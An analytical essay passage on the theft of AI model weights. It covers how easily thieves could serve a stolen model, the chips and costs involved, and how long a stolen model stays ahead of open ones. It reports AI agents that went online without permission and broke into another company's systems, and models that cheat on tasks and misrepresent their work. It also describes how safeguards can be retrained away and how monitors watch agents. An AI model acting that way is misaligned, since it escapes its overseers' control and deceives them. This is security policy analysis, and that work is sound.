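Speed is harder to carry over, because the fastest code uses instructions that only certain chips have. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, initially relied on libraries that failed on Nvidia's consumer chips, which lack some of the instructions found on its data-centre chips. In May 2026 a programmer called jasl (2026), in *Add SM12x support for DeepSeek V4 Flash with essential fixes*, offered a port for the consumer chips to vLLM, one of the two main free programs for serving large models. The proposal grew from 34 sets of changes to 109 and was still awaiting acceptance.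 BestHub's *Why Deploying DeepSeek‑V4 Locally with vLLM Is So Challenging* reports that plug-ins already run V4 on hardware even further from the original, chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. This work is laborious and requires specialists, but they are adapting known arithmetic to a new machine, and a government that wants to use domestic chips will already employ people who do it.

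### Serving software that took months to tune

Large models need complex serving software to run efficiently. A model like DeepSeek's contains "experts", blocks of weights, only a few of which are used for any given token. Engineers spread the experts over many chips and must keep all the chips busy. They also use separate chips to process the user's prompt and to write the answer, because the two jobs place different demands on the hardware.

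In May 2025, less than four months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported that an outside team had matched DeepSeek's own serving performance using 96 rented Nvidia chips and SGLang, the other main free program. *Deploying DeepSeek with SGLang*, a summary of that work, reports that the tuning produced up to five times the output of a plain set-up on the same chips. A thief could therefore have run the model without the tuning, but each answer would have cost more. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) shows that by July the same methods were serving Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, nine days after its release.

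By 2026 the delay had often disappeared. According to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), SGLang could run DeepSeek-V4 on the day it came out, despite its new attention design, and the team behind SGLang could continue training the model that day.

But these teams had help that a thief would not get. DeepSeek had published several of the components that the May 2025 team used. vLLM (2026) had to change core parts of its program for Kimi K3, and Moonshot itself contributed code for one of the hardest pieces, reusing earlier computations when prompts begin the same way. Support on launch day usually means the developer has shared details in advance. Even so, LMCache's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* warned users against a development version of vLLM that could not load the real weights, although both the model and its design were public.

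Open-weight models therefore provide strong evidence that outsiders can serve very large models about as well as their developers once they know the architecture. They provide much weaker evidence about how long outsiders would take with a design that nobody had explained to them. A thief who had also copied the victim's serving code could avoid much of that delay.

### Tools built around the model

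Customers of an AI company often use more than the model itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs the model in a "harness", software that manages long tasks and lets the model read files and run commands. A thief who takes only the weights does not get the harness, and the model may do worse in a different one, particularly if the developer trained the model with the original harness.

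At the end of March 2026, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations taken down, but a programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other languages, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Thieves could also get a harness without a leak, because OpenAI and Google both publish the source code of their programming assistants. Stolen weights would not reproduce the private databases or partner agreements that other products depend on, but they would reproduce the model's ability to write, reason and program, which is what a state would most likely want.

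### Free software as borrowed skill

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm needs research of its own to make use of other people's. Free serving software weakens that need for finished models. Engineers who understand an architecture write code for it once, and everyone else can run the model without understanding it. For example, vLLM's ready-made recipe *DeepSeek V4 Flash* offers four versions of the model, with notes on which to pick for which hardware. One release of vLLM in 2026 contained 411 changes from 212 contributors, including improvements to DeepSeek-V4 on chips from several manufacturers. A thief can use all of this without revealing which model they are running.

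How much skill the thief needs depends on what else was stolen. If the model has a published design and comes in a standard format, an amateur can have it running within a day, as LLaMA and Miqu showed. A frontier model stolen together with its code would probably take a small team of experienced engineers days or weeks, and longer if they had to move it to different chips. Many cloud companies and every large Chinese AI developer employ such people. Openly shared software and the engineers who write it already supply most of what a state or rival laboratory needs, so the software half of premise 3 holds for them. It does not hold for a thief who has only the weights of a model with a truly novel architecture. That thief needs researchers who can reconstruct the design, and they may spend months trying without knowing whether they will succeed.

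## The computing power needed to use a stolen model

The software that runs a model is free to download, but a thief has to buy, rent or smuggle the chips. Premise 3 holds only if those chips are easy to get. A couple of servers can run one copy of a very large model, but running it for a whole economy takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and very few thieves have that many.

### Fitting the weights into memory

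A chip works quickly only with data in its own memory, so the size of the weights file sets a minimum number of chips. For example, a model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for the model's record of every text it is working on. A few long tasks could fill that space. Sixteen chips have 2,256 gigabytes, more than half of which is free once the weights are loaded.

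The minimum number of chips depends on the model's size and how many bytes store each weight. Four chips can hold the same weights if the thief quantizes them to half a byte each, which usually reduces quality slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and needs at least twelve chips at one byte per weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, but even a 5-terabyte file would fit on 36 chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, sixteen cost about $1,150 a day and 36 about $2,600, which a small company could afford.

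### What theft saves

Researchers usually estimate the arithmetic of training as 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4N more. Generating a token with the finished model needs only the prediction step, so it takes about 2N operations. In a model with "experts", N counts only the parameters used for a given token, although all of the model's parameters have to fit in memory.

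Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D. Training a model therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating 3D tokens with it, whatever its size. Someone who trains a model and then generates T tokens performs 6ND + 2NT operations, while a thief who generates the same T tokens performs only 2NT. The share of the total that the thief avoids is

6ND / (6ND + 2NT) = 3D / (3D + T)

With 30 trillion training tokens, 3D is 90 trillion, and the share depends on how much the thief uses the model.

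| Tokens the thief generates | Share of the total computing cost avoided |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 98.9% |
| 10 trillion | 90% |
| 90 trillion | 50% |
| 1,000 trillion | 8.3% |
| 10,000 trillion | 0.9% |

A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, as much text as 7.5 million novels. Most spies would never need that much, so theft saves them nearly all the arithmetic of training and running a model of their own. The thief saves the same amount of arithmetic in every row of the table. It is a tiny share of the total in the last row because running the model takes so much more arithmetic there.

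The formula leaves out two large uses of computing power that a thief also avoids. One is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt many problems and adjusts the weights according to how well it does. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much computing power for this stage of Grok 4 as for pre-training, the main stage that 6ND describes. The other is experiments, including failed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

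A third omission makes theft look more attractive than it is. Chips do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train. During training, a chip reads a weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. When it generates an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each one, so its arithmetic units sit idle while it reads. Serving software reduces this idle time by generating many answers at once, but this doesn't help a thief who has only one task.

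If development takes *m* times as much computation as 6ND, and each generated token takes *k* times as much chip time as the formula assumes, the share becomes 3*m*D / (3*m*D + *k*T). Suppose reinforcement learning doubles the computation needed for development, experiments double it again, and chips are a quarter as efficient in serving as in training. Then *m* and *k* are both 4, and the table doesn't change. Nobody outside the companies knows the true values, but the two errors shift the share in opposite directions.

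Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, when it served around a billion users. As a rough estimate, a thief's inference would therefore take as much computing power in a year as OpenAI's R&D only if the thief had an audience about as large as ChatGPT's, which would be impossible to serve in secret.

### When models think for longer

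Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it reason for longer. They pay for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord estimated that using longer reasoning in place of a tenfold increase in pre-training makes each use about ten times as expensive.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that this shift makes stolen weights less valuable. He imagines that the computing power used for training stays at about the level of GPT-5, while the amount used for each answer grows a hundredfold. The thief gets the training for free but still has to pay for all the inference, which would then be most of the cost of using the model at scale. In the formula, T grows a hundredfold. A thief whose work used to take a trillion tokens would need 100 trillion, and the share avoided would fall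 from 99 per cent to 47. The same chips would also run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Ord concludes only that the value of securing weights would fall "somewhat".

His argument is about money, and it compares the thief with someone who could have trained the same model. Most thieves couldn't have trained it at any price, because they lack the recipe, the chips or both. Without the theft they would have to use a weaker model, which also costs money to run. A Chinese laboratory with its own reasoning models already pays for heavy inference. If a stolen model were about the same size and reasoned for about as long, the laboratory could run it on the same chips and get better answers for roughly the same cost.

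Ord also describes a way of using inference that would make the file more valuable again. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The finished program reached a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players, when it searched through possible moves. Without searching, it still played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055. If the method worked as well for language models, a thief would get the benefit of all that inference without having to run it. Ord was unsure whether it would, and in October 2025 he had not seen a laboratory succeed with it.

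Ord's own exception matters most for security. A thief who wants a few hard tasks done, such as finding information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't have to run the model at scale. That thief can use a lot of computing power on each task, and longer reasoning brings more models up to the required level. This makes older and smaller models more worth stealing. A free open-weight model might also be good enough with longer reasoning, and then the thief wouldn't need to steal anything. But Ord notes that the gains from longer reasoning often level off, so a weak model may never reach the required level.

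### A difficult task for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured what one hard hacking task costs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its toughest test of hacking ability, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but had no login details for it. It had to take control of the company's research systems by recovering an encoded form of the administrator's password.

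GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the formula above, training a model on 30 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as 1.2 million median-length runs. A thief who wanted to break into a dozen networks with a stolen model would therefore avoid nearly all of the model's cost.

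The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The even older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results complicate Ord's argument because they suggest that better weights can reduce the inference a task needs. A thief who stole the newest of the three models would save on every later task as well as on training.

AISI's test was easier than an attack on a real company. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked the security updates released since September 2026. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and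 had no real users, cloud services or old equipment. The models' goal was to recover one password, which is narrower than most attackers' goals.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results. This caveat matters less for a stolen model, because the developer cannot monitor someone who runs the weights on their own machines, and a little extra training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse.

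The $168 is the price of using the model on its developer's service, where thousands of customers share the chips. A thief has to keep the whole model in memory even for a single task. If GPT-6.2 Astra fitted on sixteen rented chips and ran as fast as it does on the developer's service, renting them for 15.4 hours at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $740, less than the price of many office computers. The thief could lower the cost per attack by attacking several networks at once.

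### What a small group or a weaker state could run

The next table compares training a model with running a stolen copy on the same chips. It assumes a model with 100 billion parameters in use and 30 trillion training tokens. It also assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, which is plausible for Nvidia's H100, and a quarter of that when running the model. An "agent" is one copy of the model working around the clock at the pace of the median AISI run.

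| Chips | Time for the final training run | Agents that the same chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 89 years | 6 |
| 250 | 5.7 years | 95 |
| 10,000 | 52 days | 3,800 |
| 100,000 | 5 days | 38,000 |

The figures are rough. The chips might support more agents, because agents often reread the same text and good software can reuse its earlier work on it. With badly tuned software, they would support far fewer. The training times leave out reinforcement learning and experiments. Even so, the first two rows show why a stolen recipe would be nearly useless to someone with a few hundred chips, while stolen weights could be useful within days.

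A few hundred chips are not hard to get. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, cites a vendor who told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. Selling such chips inside China is legal, even though American law forbids exporting them there. Someone who can't buy chips may be able to rent them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies worldwide offer for rent the computing power of about 9 million H100 chips, measured by peak arithmetic speed.

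Renting carries a risk for the thief, who has to put the stolen file on somebody else's computers. But an order for sixteen chips would hardly stand out among those 9 million. Ord points out that inference, unlike training, can take place in many locations. He therefore expects monitoring large data centres, checking the identity of cloud customers and controlling chip exports to be less effective against inference.

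Most states other than the United States and China have little AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's supply since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so, and those under heavy sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea, presumably have a tiny part of that. Such a state could still gather a few hundred chips and run about a hundred agents on hacking or weapons research. It could not offer the model to its whole population for demanding work or replace a large part of its workforce with agents. Those uses would take tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a state with that many could train its own models.

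### What Chinese laboratories could run

China has far more computing power than Iran or North Korea. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents |
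|---|---|
| Foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips that Chinese companies designed themselves | 904,000 |
| Foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that China's AI industry does, came to almost the same total. Both involve a lot of guesswork, especially about the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. OpenAI's entire fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the chips in China do as much arithmetic per watt as OpenAI's, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch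 AI's range.

The total probably understates how well China could run a stolen model. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export rules, which limited arithmetic speed. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of an H200 but unusually fast memory, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 for running models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each counted as one H100, China's total would rise to about 4.1 million. The export rules therefore did more to slow the training of new models than the use of finished ones.

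A Chinese laboratory with 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, could run about 38,000 agents under the table's assumptions. It could assign them to programming, hacking or its own research, or use the chips to sell the model to customers under another name. It would not need to build a data centre first, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors. The main drawback would be taking chips away from its own models, but a laboratory that had just acquired a much better one would probably want to do that anyway.

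China's supply of computing power may now grow more slowly. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new American rules will restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, which are the largest source of that supply in ChinaTalk's count. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Domestic production cannot soon make up the difference, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. These limits would hold back the training of new Chinese models, but the chips already in the country could still run a stolen one.

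The United States could also still get much more work than China from the same model. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US lead in computing power at about nine to one and argues that more computing power means more AI workers in research, the economy and, if necessary, the military. If both countries had the same weights, the United States could run roughly nine times as many copies. That would matter a great deal in a long economic contest, but much less to a Chinese intelligence agency with a few hundred networks to break into, because even 10,000 chips could run more agents than the agency had targets.

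## Whether a stolen model can supply the skill its thief lacks

Apart from the difference in ease of use, a stolen AI model can do skilled work that a stolen blueprint can't. Engineers with a blueprint had to interpret it and do all the work themselves. A capable model can write code, find faults in it, run experiments and explain other people's documents. A thief who copies one therefore gains some skilled labour, which may make other stolen material easier to use.

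1. Past thieves gained slowly partly because they lacked skilled people.
2. A capable model has some of the missing skill.
3. So a thief with a stolen model needs fewer skilled people to use a stolen training recipe.

If the argument is right, premise 2, that a thief must add much to a stolen recipe, applies less to a thief who has also taken the weights. Linwei Ding had a company of three people and thousands of pages about Google's computing platform. A good model could have read the pages and started adapting the software to chips available to him, though he would still have had to pay for the chips. The Soviet bomb project would have gained less from such a model, because it already had excellent physicists and was short of uranium.

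A thief can also use an open-weight model, instead of a stolen one, to read the stolen pages, and nobody outside will see what the thief is using it for. AI therefore weakens premise 2 somewhat even if every developer keeps its weights safe. Stealing weights helps only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best one the thief could have used anyway.

### Banerjee's case for stealing an unreleased model

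That difference is largest for a model that its developer has not released. Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty essay, that theft is most valuable in this case, particularly if the model speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that speeds up its AI research fivefold. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier to overtake the leader.

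Banerjee doubts that weights are worth much to a thief who wants money or know-how. A state like Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. Selling access would also risk exposure, since a developer can train a model to give a set response to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on a suspicious service. Another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but it would have little reason to if free models were only a couple of months behind. The thief would also learn little from the weights about how to train the next model.

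These reasons do not cover every use of a stolen model. Banerjee lists misuse, such as mass surveillance and weapons development, as a separate motive, and the AISI hacking test suggests that a few cheap runs could be very valuable to an intelligence agency. The claim about unreleased models is more convincing, because a thief can often pay to use a released model, perhaps through a front company, but theft may be the only way to use an unreleased one.

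The claim that the thief would leapfrog OpenAI is harder to accept, because OpenAI would still have GPT-8. The theft would remove one of OpenAI's advantages but wouldn't put the thief ahead. To overtake OpenAI, the thief would also need more chips, better researchers or a rival that had slowed down.

### Skilled work with few people

A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much technical work models can now do. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages, but rewriting the proof so that a computer could check every step was a long-standing goal. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude models did this in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher directed dozens of agents, which worked on a platform built for formalising mathematics.

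Two months later Anthropic repeated the work without the researcher's direction or the special platform. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that finished in 28.7 hours. The team used a third as many output tokens as the September team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. It also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left. The agents otherwise organised themselves, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes.

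The most important detail for a thief is that the agents used ordinary tools: a command line, a file editor, standard software for storing code and a common type of database, all of which anyone can get for free. In the September project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work, and the special platform solved that problem. The newer model needed much less help of that kind, so a thief who took only its weights would be missing less.

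The agents also had a program that checked whether each proof was correct, and mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. AI researchers often lack advantages like these. To test a new training method, they have to train models with it, which takes chips and time, and then decide whether the improvement will carry over to a larger model.

A thief with a stolen recipe needs engineering work done, and such work is usually easier to check. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an internal model that rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source biology models in just under four weeks and made them about four times as fast on average. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that those models helped its engineers complete software migrations from one system to another that would otherwise have been infeasible. Adapting a stolen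 training codebase to different chips is the same general kind of work.

A stolen model cannot help with its own installation until it runs, but other models can, as Claude and Gemini did for the programmer who took apart Gemma 3n. Once a slow version works, the thief can use it to improve its own serving software.

Models are still unreliable enough that someone has to check their work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. It adds that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A large laboratory has people who would notice a faked result, but a thief who stole the model to make up for a lack of such people might not notice until an expensive training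 run failed.

### How much models speed up AI research

The evidence on how much AI helps with technical work has changed quickly. In an experiment in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20 per cent, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). A follow-up had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

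The most detailed measurement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

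The estimate rests on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic had said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. So models supply a lot of engineering but little research judgment. That is a serious gap for a laboratory trying to invent new methods, but it matters less to one with a stolen recipe, because the recipe already records the results of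 other researchers' judgment.

A doubling at Anthropic does not mean that a thief's research would double, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period, when models were much less useful, and a rival laboratory already has decent models of its own. A small pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring what such a rival would gain. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is roughly what a thief might gain on such a task by replacing an older model with a better stolen one, but this was a pilot with a single task, which suits AI well.

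### An illustration: five times the labour

Faster researchers do not speed up research by the same factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that research output Y depends on research labour L and computing power for experiments C as follows:

Y = √(L × C)

If a stolen model multiplies the thief's labour by five and the number of chips stays the same, output rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If computing power is the bottleneck, output hardly rises, because the laboratory already has more ideas than it can test.

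Cotra (2026) applies the same square-root rule in reverse in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, squaring a speed-up in research to find how much faster the researchers must be working. By that rule, Banerjee's GPT-8, which makes research five times as fast overall, would have to multiply labour by 25.

The square root gives labour and computing power equal importance, and nobody knows whether that is right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives preferred exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, but describes anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour as somewhat plausible. The table shows the factor by which research output would rise if the number of chips stayed the same.

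| Labour multiplied by | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 (square root) | Exponent 0.7 | Computing power is the true bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 1 |

The last column is an extreme case, but researchers have not ruled out something close to it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. One suggested that labour can replace computing power. The other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that each is of limited use without the other. Which result is right may depend on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, a thief with few chips and a good stolen model could make real progress.

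Estimates of how much AI has multiplied labour also differ widely. Redwood Research guessed about 1.55 times at Anthropic in April 2026, Kwa guessed about 2.5 in July, and Cotra guessed perhaps 10 in November. Better models explain part of the increase, but the methods also differ. Kwa started from Anthropic's staff producing eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the square-root rule gives 2.8. Kwa lowered this slightly because AI speeds up routine code more than important code.

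A thief would probably gain less than the table's figures imply, because AI labour also needs chips. If the thief uses half its chips to run the stolen model and half for experiments, five times the labour multiplies output by √(5 × 0.5), or about 1.6. The best split depends on how much labour each extra chip provides, but a shortage of chips will limit a laboratory's output under any split.

A victim with more chips can get more research out of the same model. Suppose the thief has as many researchers as the victim but a tenth of the chips, which is roughly China's position relative to the United States in Parrack's estimate. If only the victim has a model that multiplies labour by five, its research output is √(5 × 10), or about 7.1, times the thief's. After the theft, it is still √10, or about 3.2, times the thief's. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards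 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more computing power on their models than the public does. That figure is loose, but a secret project with a few hundred chips would also have far less computing power than the companies.

An early lead would matter much more if better models produced better models with no further growth in staff or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated that research productivity rises by about 9 per cent with each extra point on an index of AI capability. They thought 15 per cent was necessary for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but they saw signs that the effect was growing. If the effect passed 15 per cent, a laboratory that stole a good model could keep accelerating with the chips it already had.

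### What the weights reveal about training

A stolen model can also give the thief information about how its developer works. Banerjee thinks that a thief would learn the architecture but little else. The file does not list the training data or its order, the problems the developer set during reinforcement learning, or the experiments that failed. Even if weights reveal some of the innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, the thief is still far from having the full training recipe.

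Banerjee makes an exception for models that have learned their developer's secrets. If OpenAI trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to learn some of the company's methods by asking the model. The same could be true of a model that keeps learning while the company's researchers use it. One reader of the essay doubted that current models have such documents in their training data, and outsiders cannot check. But a company has a reason to include them, because a model that knows the company's code would be more useful to its engineers.

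A thief who questioned such a model would need some expertise or spare chips to tell real secrets from plausible ones the model made up. Developers can also keep sensitive documents out of the training data and let the model look them up when it needs them, so that stolen weights would contain nothing about them.

Know-how seems to be valuable to rivals even without the weights. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and METR's findings included information about training but no copy of the model.

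### Removing the safeguards

Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A thief with the weights would not need to be vetted. With its safeguards removed, the stolen model could help with work that its developer would refuse to support, which makes it more useful to a weapons programme as skilled labour than the version on public sale.

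Other protections are separate from the model and stay behind when someone steals it. Martin reports that in the Fermat experiment, one program checked every command before it ran and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. These systems protect the developer as well as the public. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be working separately, set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A thief who ran a similar group of agents without good monitoring could lose control of them in the same way, and the developer might discover the theft through an unplanned break-in.

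## How long stolen weights and stolen recipes keep their value

A thief gains from a stolen model only until something equally good is available without theft, even if the thief has the chips and staff to run it. In AI that can take just a few months, so any delay in using a stolen asset matters much more than it did for the Soviet bomb.

### Useful life

The useful life of a stolen asset is

useful life = victim's lead − time needed to put the asset to use

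The lead is how long, from the day of the theft, the thief would otherwise have taken to get an equally good model. If the lead is six months, a thief who can run stolen weights after two weeks has an advantage for about five and a half months, while one who steals the recipe and needs a four-month training run has an advantage for two months.

The difference is larger than those figures suggest, because the advantage shrinks as the thief's alternatives improve. When the stolen weights start working, they are 5.5 months ahead of anything else the thief could have. If progress is steady, that lead falls to zero over the next 5.5 months, averaging 2.75 months. The model trained from the recipe starts two months ahead, and its lead averages one month over the next two. Multiplying each average lead by its duration gives about 15 for the weights and 2 for the recipe, so by this measure the weights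 are worth about seven and a half times as much.

But this counts only the first model the thief trains with the recipe, and the same insights may improve later ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. So a recipe can be worth stealing even if the first model comes too late to be useful.

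Stolen weapon technology can stay useful much longer. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, left the Netherlands in 1975 with stolen designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and Iran was still using machines based on those designs forty years later.

### The lead over free models

A thief without a good model of its own can download an open-weight one, so the advantage it gains from stealing a top closed model is that model's lead over the best open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated that this lead averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lead grows to six months if the open-weight model must have a strictly higher estimated score than the model it is catching up with.

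In the most recent measurement, from December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model followed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

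Other tests give similar or longer gaps. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity.

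The table applies these gaps to a thief who relies on free models and steals a closed one on the day it is released. It assumes the thief needs two weeks to start using the weights and four months to train a model from the recipe.

| Measurement | Gap in months | Useful life of weights | Useful life of the recipe's first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 | 2.5 | None |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 | 3.5 | None |
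| Epoch AI, stricter comparison | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Barry, hacking only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 2 to 3 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 8 | 7.5 | 4 |

The longer gaps may be more accurate. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The gap would grow if companies stopped publishing their weights.

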